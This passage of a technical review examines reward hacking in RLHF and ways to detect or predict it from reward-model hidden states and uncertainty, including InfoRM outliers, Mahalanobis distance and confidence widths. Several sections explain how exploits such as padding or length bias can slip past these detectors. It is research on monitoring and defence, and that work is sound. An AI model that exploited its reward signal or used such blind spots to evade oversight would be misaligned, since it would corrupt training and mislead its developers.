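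Nobody seems to have used dispersion to forecast which exploits a policy will find, or even which of several reward models it will exploit most. In their policy experiments, Hong and colleagues compare two reward models at a time and measure the effect of changing the loss.

The penalty's benefit has not consistently carried over to other settings either. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried it on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and average accuracy on RewardBench was 72.23% with the penalty and 72.25% without. Accuracy rose by a percentage point on safety pairs and fell by a percentage point on reasoning pairs.

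A single number read from the reward model is also not enough to predict when hacking will start. Deng and colleagues argue that the starting policy alone cannot predict this, because several parts of the training recipe affect when hacking begins. Dispersion has the same limitation, because it stays the same whatever policy, prompts and drift penalty the developers choose.

Researchers have found a clearer signal of hacking in the policy's final-layer activations. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) tracks "energy loss", roughly how much the activations shrink as they pass through that layer. Energy loss increased steadily during reinforcement learning, and increased excessively in hacked responses. This signal appears only once training is under way, so it can detect hacking but not predict it beforehand.

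### Pairs that lie close together

Xie and colleagues are concerned with the opposite problem, too little distance between the two responses in a pair. With d for the score gap r_chosen − r_rejected, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to w is −(1 − σ(d))(h_chosen − h_rejected). The size of the update to the reward head is therefore

(1 − σ(d)) × |h_chosen − h_rejected|

The first factor is the prediction error, which is large when the reward model ranks the pair wrongly. The second is the distance, which does not directly depend on whether the ranking is right. For example, if the reward model misranks two pairs by the same amount, d = −1, both have a prediction error of 0.73. If the responses are 2 apart in one pair and 20 apart in the other, the update sizes are 1.5 and 14.6.

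The backbone's gradient has size (1 − σ(d)) × |(J_chosen − J_rejected)ᵀw|, where J holds the derivatives of h with respect to the backbone's weights. Xie and colleagues assume that J varies smoothly, so that the difference between the two J's is at most L times the distance between the two hidden states. Combining both parts, the whole update is at most

(1 − σ(d)) × √(1 + L²|w|²) × |h_chosen − h_rejected|

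For the backbone, this is only an upper bound, and the assumption could fail for two texts whose similar hidden states come from different computations. But the measurements are consistent with the assumption, since gradients grew steadily with distance among pairs with nearly the same score gap.

On RewardBench, reasoning pairs had the closest responses and the smallest gradients. Many of these pairs consist of two nearly identical solutions, one with a single decisive mistake. A safety pair may instead contain a refusal and a full answer, which lie far apart. The standard loss therefore trains the reward model least on the pairs whose responses are hardest for it to distinguish.

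The remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by μ/|h_chosen − h_rejected|, where μ is a running average of the distance. Across two base models and two datasets, accuracy rose by 3 to 8 percentage points on reasoning pairs and by 1.2 to 1.7 points on average over all categories. Most of the pairs that NormBT newly ranked correctly were close pairs. In best-of-n with up to 402 responses per prompt, the NormBT reward model also selected responses with higher gold scores than reward models trained with the standard loss or three variants of it.

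Under this objective, close pairs probably indicate slow learning, caused by low reward variance, more often than they indicate that the policy will learn something bad. If a subtly wrong solution is close to the correct one, the policy can get almost the full reward without being right, which matters most on problems it cannot solve. But the wrong solution cannot outscore the correct one by much. With |w| = 1, a distance of 0.1 and a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy shifts the odds towards the wrong response by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. By comparison, the padded response in the earlier example gained a factor of 3.3 million at the same β.

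GRPO can make small reward gaps matter because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the responses in a group lie close together, a reward gap of 0.1 can matter as much as a gap of 10 would in a more varied group. A reward model that ranks a close pair the wrong way round can then seriously misdirect training.

Xie and colleagues report gold scores averaged over 1,000 prompts, so their results do not show whether exploits clustered on prompts where pairs were close. An auditor could test this by measuring the distance between a correct response and a subtly wrong one for each prompt, then computing the AUROC of that distance as a predictor of which prompts a policy later exploited.

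### Regularising the hidden states directly

Researchers were altering hidden states to make reward models more robust before anyone had singled out norms or pair distances. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) observed that a new reward head has random weights, and that training through it can distort what the backbone learned in pretraining. Their generalisable reward model (GRM) keeps the next-token prediction layer alongside the reward head. Both take the same hidden states as input, and the loss is a weighted sum of the usual preference loss and a text-generation loss, so the hidden states have to remain useful for generating text.

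With 400,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter backbone, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 73.2% on familiar data and from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, a test set with different prompts and responses. With the backbone frozen, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was only 66.4%, so some change to the hidden states is necessary.

Yang and colleagues also found that in best-of-n with 7-billion-parameter reward models, the policy's gold reward rose by 1.5 with GRM and 0.5 with the standard reward model. In PPO with the standard reward models, gold reward soon began to fall while proxy reward rose, which Gao and colleagues call over-optimisation. With GRM, both rewards rose.

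This is the best evidence that the state of the backbone affects how a policy exploits a reward model. But the experiments compare training methods and don't test whether any measurement of h predicts exploitation. An audit would need evidence that a statistic computed from hidden states alone can identify the GRM models and also rank other reward models correctly.

### Collapse and embedding loss

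When two responses have exactly the same hidden state, they must get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work out what this costs. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one response to another, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the reward head. The amount by which the reward model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss then splits exactly into two parts:

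excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(Δr))]

where E is an average over prompts and pairs of responses, and Δr is the score gap. The first part, the embedding loss, is the information about preferences that collapse destroys. Changing the reward head cannot recover it. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly the scores fit the preferences that remain visible.

The agreement cost arises because annotators who disagree can produce cyclic preferences. Dong and colleagues give an example in which two-thirds of choices favour the first response over the second, two-thirds the second over the third, and two-thirds the third over the first. Suppose the representation merges the first and third responses. They then get equal scores, so the reward model predicts an even split between them, although annotators prefer the third two to one. The merged responses' preferences against the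 second also average to an even split. The embedding loss is 0.057 nats for each pair of different responses, and the agreement cost is zero if all scores are equal.

If the representation separates all three, the embedding loss vanishes, but no set of scores can fit a cycle. The three score gaps must add up to zero, while fitting the preferences would require them to add up to 3 log 2. The head minimizes its loss by scoring all three equally, which again gives a loss of 0.057 nats, so the richer representation does not reduce the total.

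In general, adding dimensions to a representation cannot increase its average squared error in p, but a lower bound on the agreement cost tends to rise. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and synthetic preferences, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and the best number depended on the dataset. The experiments used general-purpose sentence embeddings and did not involve reinforcement learning, so they provide no direct evidence about exploits.

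Agreement cost reflects real disagreement among people and may not be anyone's mistake. Embedding loss is more worrying to an auditor when the merged responses differ in quality, because a policy can then replace good responses with bad ones without losing reward. Embedding loss also depends on which responses are common. Dong and colleagues show that when a policy shifts towards high-scoring responses, the representation's error can rise or fall, depending on whether it merges those responses. A low value on the starting policy's responses therefore doesn't guarantee a low value later in training.

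Real hidden states are rarely identical, so the auditor looks for near-collapse. One way is to take pairs of responses with a clear difference in quality and divide the distance between their hidden states by the average distance between those of random responses to the same prompt. A small ratio means the pair is close to collapse. If the ratio is normal but the scores are nearly equal, the difference is present in h but the head gives it no weight. Refitting the head may correct that, whereas collapse requires retraining the backbone.

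### Why raw values do not compare

Neither high nor low values of these statistics are always safe. A wide spread of norms lets small differences in angle turn into large differences in score, but removing the norm made reward models worse. Responses that lie too close together hide real errors, while extra dimensions may carry length, formatting, or disagreements that no score can settle. Effective rank is similarly ambiguous in computer vision, where *RankMe* (2022) proposed it as a measure of the quality of a pretrained model's representations. Within one training method, a higher rank usually accompanied better classification, but on a dataset of car photographs the model with the highest rank was not the best. High rank seemed necessary there but not sufficient.

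The raw values also depend on the architecture. For example, effective rank cannot exceed the length of h or the number of texts. In *IdEst* (2026), two vision models from one family had similar accuracy but very different effective ranks because the larger model produced longer vectors.

The result also depends on where the auditor reads the vector. According to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, models of the usual design apply a layer normalisation just before the reward head. In Llama and Qwen models, this step rescales every vector to the same length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Differences in |h| after this step therefore come entirely from direction. For example, with two coordinates and gains of 1 and 3, a vector along the second coordinate comes out three times as long as one along the first. Before this step, vectors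 also differ in overall length, which the normalisation removes before they reach the reward head.

A more basic reason to distrust raw values is that they can change without affecting the scores. If every h were ten times as long and w a tenth as long, all the scores would stay the same, and so would any policy trained on them. More generally, an invertible matrix can stretch or squeeze the hidden states in any direction, and a matching change to w keeps the scores the same. Two reward models could therefore be equally exploitable but have very different norms, distances and effective ranks.

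Comparisons between reward models are safer when the models share a base model and training recipe and are measured on the same texts. Ratios also help, such as the standard deviation of the norm divided by its mean, or the change in effective rank between training data and new data. The scale of h drifts even within one training run. When Xie and colleagues removed the running average that corrects for this drift, NormBT's average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 73.6% to 67.8%, well below that of the standard loss. Ratios correct for overall scale but not for stretching that differs by direction. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this stretching by measuring each direction relative to the variation in a reference set.

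## Measuring how far responses lie from familiar data

Gao and colleagues suspected that gold reward falls because the policy moves towards responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the reward model's hidden states are for a given response. Unlike norm dispersion, it does not change when the hidden states are scaled or stretched.

### From hidden states to p-values

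The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample responses from the starting policy, run them through the reward model and store h for each one. These form the reference set.
2. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the stored vectors. Σ records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.
3. For a new response, compute the distance D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).
4. Convert D² to a p-value, the probability that a random reference response lies at least as far from the mean. If the reference vectors are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as h has coordinates.

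With a threshold of p < 0.01, the test flags about 1% of ordinary responses, so flagging 1% of new responses is no cause for concern.

Real hidden states are not exactly normal, so it is safer to set the threshold using held-out reference responses, flagging a new response only if it lies farther out than 99% of them. The third step also needs more reference responses than h has coordinates, because otherwise Σ has no inverse. If h has 4,096 coordinates, that means at least 4,097 responses, and many more for a stable estimate.

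What the distance measures depends on the reference set. Distance from the starting policy's responses shows how far the policy has moved. Gao and colleagues' explanation concerns distance from the preference data, which shows how far a response lies from what the reward model was trained on. The two distances can differ considerably, because developers often train reward models on responses written by models other than the starting policy.

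### An exploit along an ordinary direction

Suppose h has two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero and standard deviations 2 and 0.5, and the reward head is w = (1, 0). With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is e^(−D²/2).

| Response | Distance | p-value | Score above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 2/0.5 = 4 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| (4, 0) | 4/2 = 2 | 0.14 | 4 |

The test flags (0, 2), which gains no reward, and passes (4, 0), which gains 4 points. If the first coordinate tracks length and the starting policy already writes both short and long answers, a policy can pad its answers without triggering the test.

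In general, a response at distance D can score at most D × √(wᵀΣw) above average, where √(wᵀΣw) is the standard deviation of the reference scores. In this example, the standard deviation is 2 and the test passes any response closer than about 3.03, so a response can score up to about 6.1 points above average and still pass.

The problem gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. With 128 coordinates, an ordinary response has a D² of around 128, and the 1% threshold is about 168. A response that is ordinary in 127 directions can therefore be √(168 − 127), or about 6.4, standard deviations from the mean in the remaining direction before the test flags it. With 4,096 coordinates, it can be about 15 standard deviations away.

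Exploits may also be fluent answers to ordinary prompts, which makes them hard to distinguish from the reference set. According to *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), the standard distance works very well on inputs that differ greatly from the reference data in both content and style. For closer cases, it proposes a relative distance that subtracts the distance to a background distribution. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) applied a simplified relative distance to language-model activations to distinguish requests in its harmlessness data from those in its helpfulness data. The simplified version had a higher AUROC than the standard distance at every layer and model size tested. But neither distance takes w into account, so neither focuses on the directions that a policy would be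 rewarded for exploiting.

### The information bottleneck in InfoRM

The most developed use of these distances on reward models relies on a modified architecture. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, inserted a bottleneck between the backbone and the score, so that the reward model has to compress each text into a short vector S. Training aims to maximise

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where X is the text, Y is the annotator's choice and I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards S for predicting the choice. The second charges it for any other information about the text, at a price β (not the drift penalty).

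Neither term can be computed directly for long texts, so InfoRM optimises a bound instead. An extra layer outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each coordinate of S, typically 128 of them. The reward model draws S from the corresponding normal distributions, and a small network turns it into a score. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus β times the KL divergence of those distributions from a standard normal one. Each coordinate costs

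½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²)

A coordinate with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every text adds no penalty and carries no information. One with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a penalty of 2.3 nats, which adds 0.23 to the loss at β = 0.1. Training will tend to keep such a coordinate only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than that.

InfoRM's bottleneck removes information that does not help predict annotators' choices, but exploitable information, such as length, may well help predict them. Still, the bottleneck seems to weaken length bias in practice, since policies trained against InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers than those trained against a standard reward model.

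Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and proxy reward models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In one setting, they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the preference pairs. Late in PPO training with the standard reward model, gold reward fell while proxy reward rose, whereas both kept rising with InfoRM.

Ordinary accuracy would not have revealed this advantage. A 2025 extension, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues), compared standard and InfoRM reward models built on four base models. On held-out pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, which also supplied training pairs, the two types differed in accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. On RewardBench, InfoRM was ahead by 1.2 to 3.8 points.

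### Hacked responses as outliers

Hacked responses lie far from the starting policy's responses in InfoRM's compressed space. The 2024 paper showed this on 16 datasets. The extension repeated the analysis with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on 15 datasets each, and measured Mahalanobis distance from the starting policy's responses. In every setting, hacked responses were much farther away than normal responses from the same trained policy. The two groups overlapped heavily when measured by Euclidean distance, and cosine distance was near zero for almost all responses.

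This method also works on policies that were not trained against InfoRM. In 2024, Miao and colleagues used InfoRM to examine responses from policies trained against a standard reward model. An auditor could do the same by training an InfoRM model on the audited reward model's preference data. However, the distances would come from the InfoRM model's representations and would not be direct evidence about the audited model's.

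GPT-4 classified responses as hacked or normal, using instructions that listed three signs of hacking: severe repetition, refusing a harmless request out of excessive caution, and straying far from the question. A fluent answer with a false claim or an invented reference would probably have counted as normal. The results therefore show that InfoRM separates obvious failures, but not whether it separates subtle ones. Counting repeated phrases and searching for refusals might also catch many of the same responses, but Miao and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance only with other distances.

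High scores may explain some of the separation between hacked and normal responses. If the score were a linear function of S, a response scoring ten standard deviations above the reference average would lie at a distance of at least ten, however good it was. InfoRM's scoring network is not linear, so this bound does not strictly apply, but a fair test would still compare hacked and normal responses with similar proxy rewards.

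### Counting outliers during training

The 2024 paper summarised the outliers with a cluster separation index. It groups the trained policy's responses into clusters, measures the Euclidean distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the starting policy, and adds up these distances, weighted by cluster size. For example, 90 responses in a cluster 0.5 away and 10 in a cluster 8 away give 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 8 = 125. The index depends on the number of responses and the scale of S, so its raw values are hard to compare across reward models.

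With the standard reward model, the index for helpfulness prompts jumped between steps 600 and 700 and then stayed high. Miao and colleagues proposed stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times the average of its earlier changes.

The extension replaced the index with the Mahalanobis outlier probability, the share of responses with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01. With the standard reward model, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, and win rates against the starting policy fell late in training. The win rates are better evidence than the observation by Miao and colleagues that the share rose when outliers appeared in plots of S, which is almost true by definition. Stopping when the outlier share rose gave a better policy than training with a KL penalty.

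The four steps leave out some of the processing behind the p-values. Miao and colleagues first apply a mapping that preserves local structure and makes hacked responses stand out more. They also filter out reference responses far from the centre, so that the rest are closer to normally distributed. This filtering shrinks Σ and makes new responses look more extreme. An auditor who copies the method should check how often it flags unfiltered, held-out responses from the starting policy.

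### Penalising distance

The extension also used the distance as a penalty during reinforcement learning, with the policy maximising

r − γD

where γ sets the penalty's strength. The best setting was γ = 0.1. Miao and colleagues derive the penalty from a worst-case estimate of the reward, which makes it a relative of last-layer confidence widths. The derivation assumes a linear reward model and preference pairs drawn from the starting policy. Their experiments met neither condition, since InfoRM's scoring network is nonlinear and the pairs came from Anthropic's published datasets.

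In the two-dimensional example, a penalty with γ = 0.1 subtracts 0.4 points from (0, 2) but only 0.2 from (4, 0), which still scores 3.8 above average. Moving farther along the first coordinate keeps raising the penalized score, because each standard deviation adds 2 points to the reward and only 0.1 to the penalty. With a linear reward head, the penalty prevents this only if γ is larger than the standard deviation of the reference scores.

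In the main experiments, GPT-4 compared the answers of policies trained in different ways, seeing each pair in both orders. These are the percentages of wins and losses on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts, with ties making up the rest:

| Base model | InfoRM against standard | InfoRM against standard with KL penalty | InfoRM with distance penalty against standard with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
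| Llama 2 7B | 63.6 to 7.6 | 34.9 to 28.4 | 42.8 to 16.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2 to 6.5 | 25.1 to 27.3 | 42.1 to 18.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.6 to 9.5 | 37.6 to 32.9 | 45.2 to 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.7 to 5.9 | 29.7 to 37.8 | 33.9 to 27.1 |

InfoRM's large lead over the standard reward model mostly disappears when the standard model is used with a KL penalty, and with two of the four base models InfoRM then loses slightly more often than it wins. Adding the distance penalty to InfoRM puts it ahead with all four. InfoRM does better on helpfulness prompts, where it wins 62% to 71% of comparisons against the standard reward model with a KL penalty and loses 9% to 15%.

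The distance penalty also beat a KL penalty when each was applied to InfoRM. It won 51% to 62% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and lost 13% to 17%. Its margin was narrower on harmlessness prompts, where it won 30% to 33% and lost 24% to 28%.

These results are good evidence that the penalty improves training, but weaker evidence that distance identifies exploits, because GPT-4 both labelled the hacked responses and judged the winners. Both evaluations would miss any exploit that GPT-4 does not detect.

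### Standard reward models

Miao and colleagues did not find the same pattern in standard reward models. The hidden states of those models were more dispersed, and outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. They conclude that the outlier probability and the distance penalty apply only to InfoRM's compressed space. This work therefore gives auditors no evidence that large Mahalanobis distances in the final hidden states of a standard reward model indicate exploits.

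The negative result is not conclusive either, because it is based on t-SNE plots. t-SNE maps vectors to two dimensions and preserves which points are neighbours, but not how far apart distant groups are. Computing distances in the original space and reporting an AUROC for separating hacked from normal responses would settle the question more directly.

Hacked responses can also differ from normal ones in the policy's own hidden states. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, labelled responses by hand during reinforcement learning, choosing eight hacked and eight normal ones for each of 100 prompts. They averaged the policy's last-layer hidden states over each prompt and response, then compared these averages using cosine similarity. The mean similarity was 0.67 between hacked responses, 0.75 between normal ones and 0.45 between a hacked and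 a normal one.

Similar wording could account for much of this. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a reward model had learned to favour apologies, and the policy apologised persistently. Their method, R2M, feeds the policy's hidden states to the reward model and updates the reward model during training. R2M improved the trained policies, but it needs a policy already in training.

### A version for use before training

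Researchers have used the outlier probability to assess responses that policies produce during reinforcement learning. To use it before training begins, an auditor needs another source of responses that the reward model might overrate, and best-of-n sampling is the obvious candidate. No one appears to have published a test of this approach.

The auditor would draw, say, 256 responses to each prompt from the starting policy, and a separate sample to use as the reference set. For n = 4, 16, 64 and 256, the auditor would keep the highest-scoring of n responses to each prompt and compute the share of these responses that are outliers. If the reward model's scores are unrelated to how unusual a response is, the share stays at about 1% for every n. If the reward model always scores outliers above other responses, and outliers are spread evenly over the prompts, the share reaches 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 47%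 at n = 64 and 92% at n = 256.

A rising outlier share would not prove that the reward model is exploitable, because unusually good responses can also be outliers. The auditor would have to score the winners with the gold measure and check whether distance separates bad winners from good ones better than length or proxy reward does. To rank reward models, the auditor would also have to test whether outlier share correlates with the degree of over-optimisation across models.

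A flat share would offer little reassurance. If S had 128 normally distributed coordinates and the score were linear, even the best of 1,000 responses would cross the 1% threshold only about 3% of the time. Best-of-n may also miss exploits that appear late in training. In the 2024 experiment, the cluster separation index did not jump until after step 600, so the exploits behind that jump may have been too rare at the start to appear in a few hundred samples. Responses from policies trained against earlier reward models could help reveal these exploits, provided that the new reward model shares some of the old ones' flaws.

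## Estimating the reward model's uncertainty

Distance measures how unusual a response is, but not how wrong its score might be. An uncertainty estimate puts an error bar on the score, which matters because optimisation favours responses whose scores are too high. Suppose 100 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model then overrates the top-scoring response by about 2.5 on average. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the average overestimate would be only about 0.25. If auditors knew where the errors could be large, they could identify where a policy has the most to gain from exploiting them.

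### Epistemic uncertainty and label noise

With too little relevant training data, many different reward models fit the data about equally well. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it. Annotators also disagree with one another and make mistakes, and no amount of data makes their next choice fully predictable. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, separates the two with a standard formula. Let Y be 1 if the annotator prefers response 1 and 0 otherwise, and let θ stand for the reward model's uncertain weights. Then

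Var(Y) = Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) + E_θ(Var[Y | θ])

Var_θ(E[Y | θ]) is the epistemic part, which measures how far the predictions of plausible reward models differ. The rest is label noise, which remains for any given set of weights. For example, suppose three equally plausible reward models predict how likely response 1 is to win:

| Pair | Predictions | Epistemic variance | Label variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
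| Annotators are split | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Data are lacking | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

For both pairs, the overall predicted preference is about 50%. When annotators are split, every plausible reward model gives the two responses equal scores, so a policy that switches from one to the other gains no reward and, by the annotators' average judgement, loses no quality. When data are lacking, the reward model the developers happened to train could badly overrate either response. Therefore only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from this lack of data, indicates where a policy might find an exploit.

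In practice, epistemic uncertainty is harder to separate from label noise. When Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of their preference pairs, the members of their ensemble disagreed much more from the start of policy training. Some of that increase is epistemic uncertainty, because noisy labels carry less information. But an auditor who compares two reward models by their average uncertainty may mostly be measuring how careful the annotators were.

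### A confidence width from the final hidden state

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, derived an error bar that needs only one reward model and the hidden states of its training data. They assume that the backbone's hidden states are sound and that the reward head is the weak point, because the head learns from the preference data alone. The derivation has four steps:

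1. Assume that some ideal head w* gives the true reward, w*·h, up to a bounded error.
2. Compute M = λI + Σhhᵀ, where the sum runs over every chosen and rejected response in the training data, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that makes M invertible.
3. Statistical theory then says that, with high probability, the trained head w satisfies (w* − w)ᵀM(w* − w) ≤ b². The head can be far from w* only in directions that the training data rarely cover.
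4. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the resulting error in a response's score, |(w* − w)·h|, is at most b√(hᵀM⁻¹h).

The last expression is the width of the error bar. The full bound adds a constant that is the same for every response, and the proof assumes an infinitely wide network. Since b is hard to compute in practice, Zhang and colleagues tuned it by trial and error. The width can therefore rank responses by uncertainty, but its absolute size means little.

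Suppose that λ = 1 and that h has two coordinates. If 99 training responses have h = (1, 0) and three have h = (0, 1), M has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With w = (1, 1) and b = 1:

| Response | Score | Width | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | √(4/100) = 0.2 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | √(4/4) = 1 | 1 to 3 |
| (20, 0) | 20 | √(400/100) = 2 | 18 to 22 |

The responses (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same score, but the error bar is five times as wide in the direction with little data. The response (20, 0) lies far outside the training data, but the bottom of its error bar is still 18. Penalising the width of the error bar can therefore fail to stop an exploit, as can penalising Mahalanobis distance.

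The width is related to the Mahalanobis distance D. If the N training vectors have mean zero and λ is negligible, M equals NΣ, where Σ is their covariance matrix, and √(hᵀM⁻¹h) equals D/√N. The two measures then rank responses identically for a given reward model and training set. Unlike D, the width shrinks as the training set grows, and it measures distance from the origin instead of from the mean. The λI term also lets the auditor compute the width from fewer responses than h has coordinates.

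Building M from single responses understates the uncertainty about features that both responses in a pair share, because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences within a pair. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, both responses have a length coordinate of 5. These pairs provide no information about the reward head's weight on length. But the length entry of M is 1 + 2,000 × 25 = 50,001, so the width for one unit of length is only 0.004b. *RewardUQ* tests a Bayesian linear head that replaces hhᵀ with (h_chosen − h_rejected)(h_chosen − h_rejected)ᵀ. The length entry and the width for one unit of length would then both be 1, which correctly shows that the weight on length is unknown. An auditor with the original pairs should probably use this version.

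### How well the width tracked errors

Zhang and colleagues tested the width on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, using 7-billion-parameter policies and reward models and a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model. They trained the policies with PPO for 1,500 steps, without a drift penalty, and sampled responses every ten steps. The width rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward grew. On the summaries, an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well than the width did, and an ensemble of five did no better. They also tested a Gaussian process, which also estimates uncertainty from final hidden states. On the summaries, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, even though proxy and gold reward still agreed.

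This evidence consists of plotted curves, with no correlation coefficient. KL and often length grow along with the gap during training, so these simpler measures might have tracked it equally well. As with InfoRM's outliers, a stricter test would compare responses with similar proxy rewards. The responses also came from policies already in training, so the result shows detection during training, not prediction beforehand.

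Zhang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each response's width during training, with mixed results. They compared the resulting policies with ordinary PPO policies. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its verdicts conflicted or it called a tie. The penalised policy won 50% of comparisons on summaries and lost 30%. On dialogue, it won 67 of 200 and lost 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

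Their main method, AdvPO, scores the policy's average hidden state with the worst plausible reward head, so uncertainties in opposite directions cancel. In the two-dimensional example, (0, 2) and (0, −2) each have a width of 1, but their average has a width of 0. AdvPO also compares the policy's responses with good reference answers. It beat PPO on summaries by 75% to 18%, but its lead shrank to 55% to 39% when PPO also used the reference answers. Much of the advantage therefore came from the references rather than the uncertainty estimate.

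### How small a change reverses an update

The direction of a training update offers another signal. In GRPO, the sign of a response's advantage decides whether the response becomes more or less likely. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the advantage is A = w·(h − h̄), where h̄ is the group's mean hidden state. Changing the head by a vector of length ε changes the advantage by at most ε|h − h̄|. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore defines the smallest change that can flip the sign as

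Δ = |A| / |h − h̄|

A small Δ means that a slightly different reward head would have pushed the policy the other way. In the earlier example, w was (1, 0.5, 0.5) and the coordinates tracked correctness, clarity and length. If A, B and C form a group, the results are:

| Response | Advantage | Distance from group mean | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and short | −0.33 | 2.11 | 0.16 |
| B: weaker and longer | −0.83 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
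| C: B with a lot of padding | 1.17 | 3.02 | 0.39 |

Training would wrongly make A less likely and C more likely, and these are the two responses with the smaller Δ. Lowering the weight on length from 0.5 to about 0.12 and slightly raising the weight on correctness would cancel C's advantage.

Δ is less helpful when the bias is strong. It equals |w||cos θ|, where θ is the angle between w and h − h̄, so it is largest for responses that differ from the group exactly as the head rewards. If the weight on length were 3, C's Δ would rise from 32% of |w| to 90%, and the exploit's advantage would look much more reliable.

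The formula covers changes to the head only, but the researchers also perturbed the whole reward model and its input embeddings. For responses from the starting policy, Δ had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the advantage kept its sign when they perturbed the whole model, and 0.67 when they perturbed the embeddings. Responses with a larger Δ were also more likely to have an advantage of the same sign under the gold reward model. An auditor could take these measurements before reinforcement learning, without the preference data. However, the measurements concern errors on the starting policy's responses. The researchers did not test whether Δ predicts which exploits a policy will learn or which reward model it will exploit most.

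The training method based on Δ, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to responses whose advantages are easy to flip, and reverses the update for the most fragile ones. The same experiments provide an outside test of AdvPO and of an ensemble with a variance penalty. These are the percentages of comparisons with reference answers that each policy won, according to the gold reward model:

| Task and base model | Standard training | Ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
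|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

AdvPO clearly helped in four settings, made no difference in one and hurt in one. The ensemble did worse than standard training on all the summary tasks. Its three members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size equal, but larger members did not help on Pythia 1B either. SignCert-PO helped most where standard training did badly. Gold reward collapsed with both SignCert-PO and standard training when the drift penalty was very small, so SignCert-PO does not replace the penalty.

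### Reward models that output a variance

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model, PURM, to output a mean score μ and a standard deviation s for each response. PURM predicts which of two responses an annotator will prefer by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over the responses' two normal score distributions. This training tends to lower s for pairs the reward model ranks correctly and raise it for pairs it ranks wrongly.

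PURM does not use s directly as its uncertainty. It measures how much a response's score distribution overlaps with those of many other responses. If two distributions have the same s, their overlap is

exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (8s²))

With s = 1, the overlap is 0.61 when the means are 2 apart and 0.01 when they are 6 apart. A response that scores far above all the others therefore counts as certain unless its s is also large. This is worrying for an audit, because a successful exploit scores far above other responses.

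PURM was slightly more accurate than a standard reward model on RewardBench, and five standard models averaged together were slightly better still. Sun and colleagues also trained policies with PPO and had GPT-4o-mini compare their answers with GPT-4o's:

| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Peak win rate | Step of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.9% | 0.492 | 49.1% | 640 |
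| Mean of five | 84.8% | 0.466 | 47.0% | 896 |
| Lowest of five | 82.4% | 0.494 | 50.3% | 896 |
| PURM | 84.2% | 0.468 | 54.7% | 960 |

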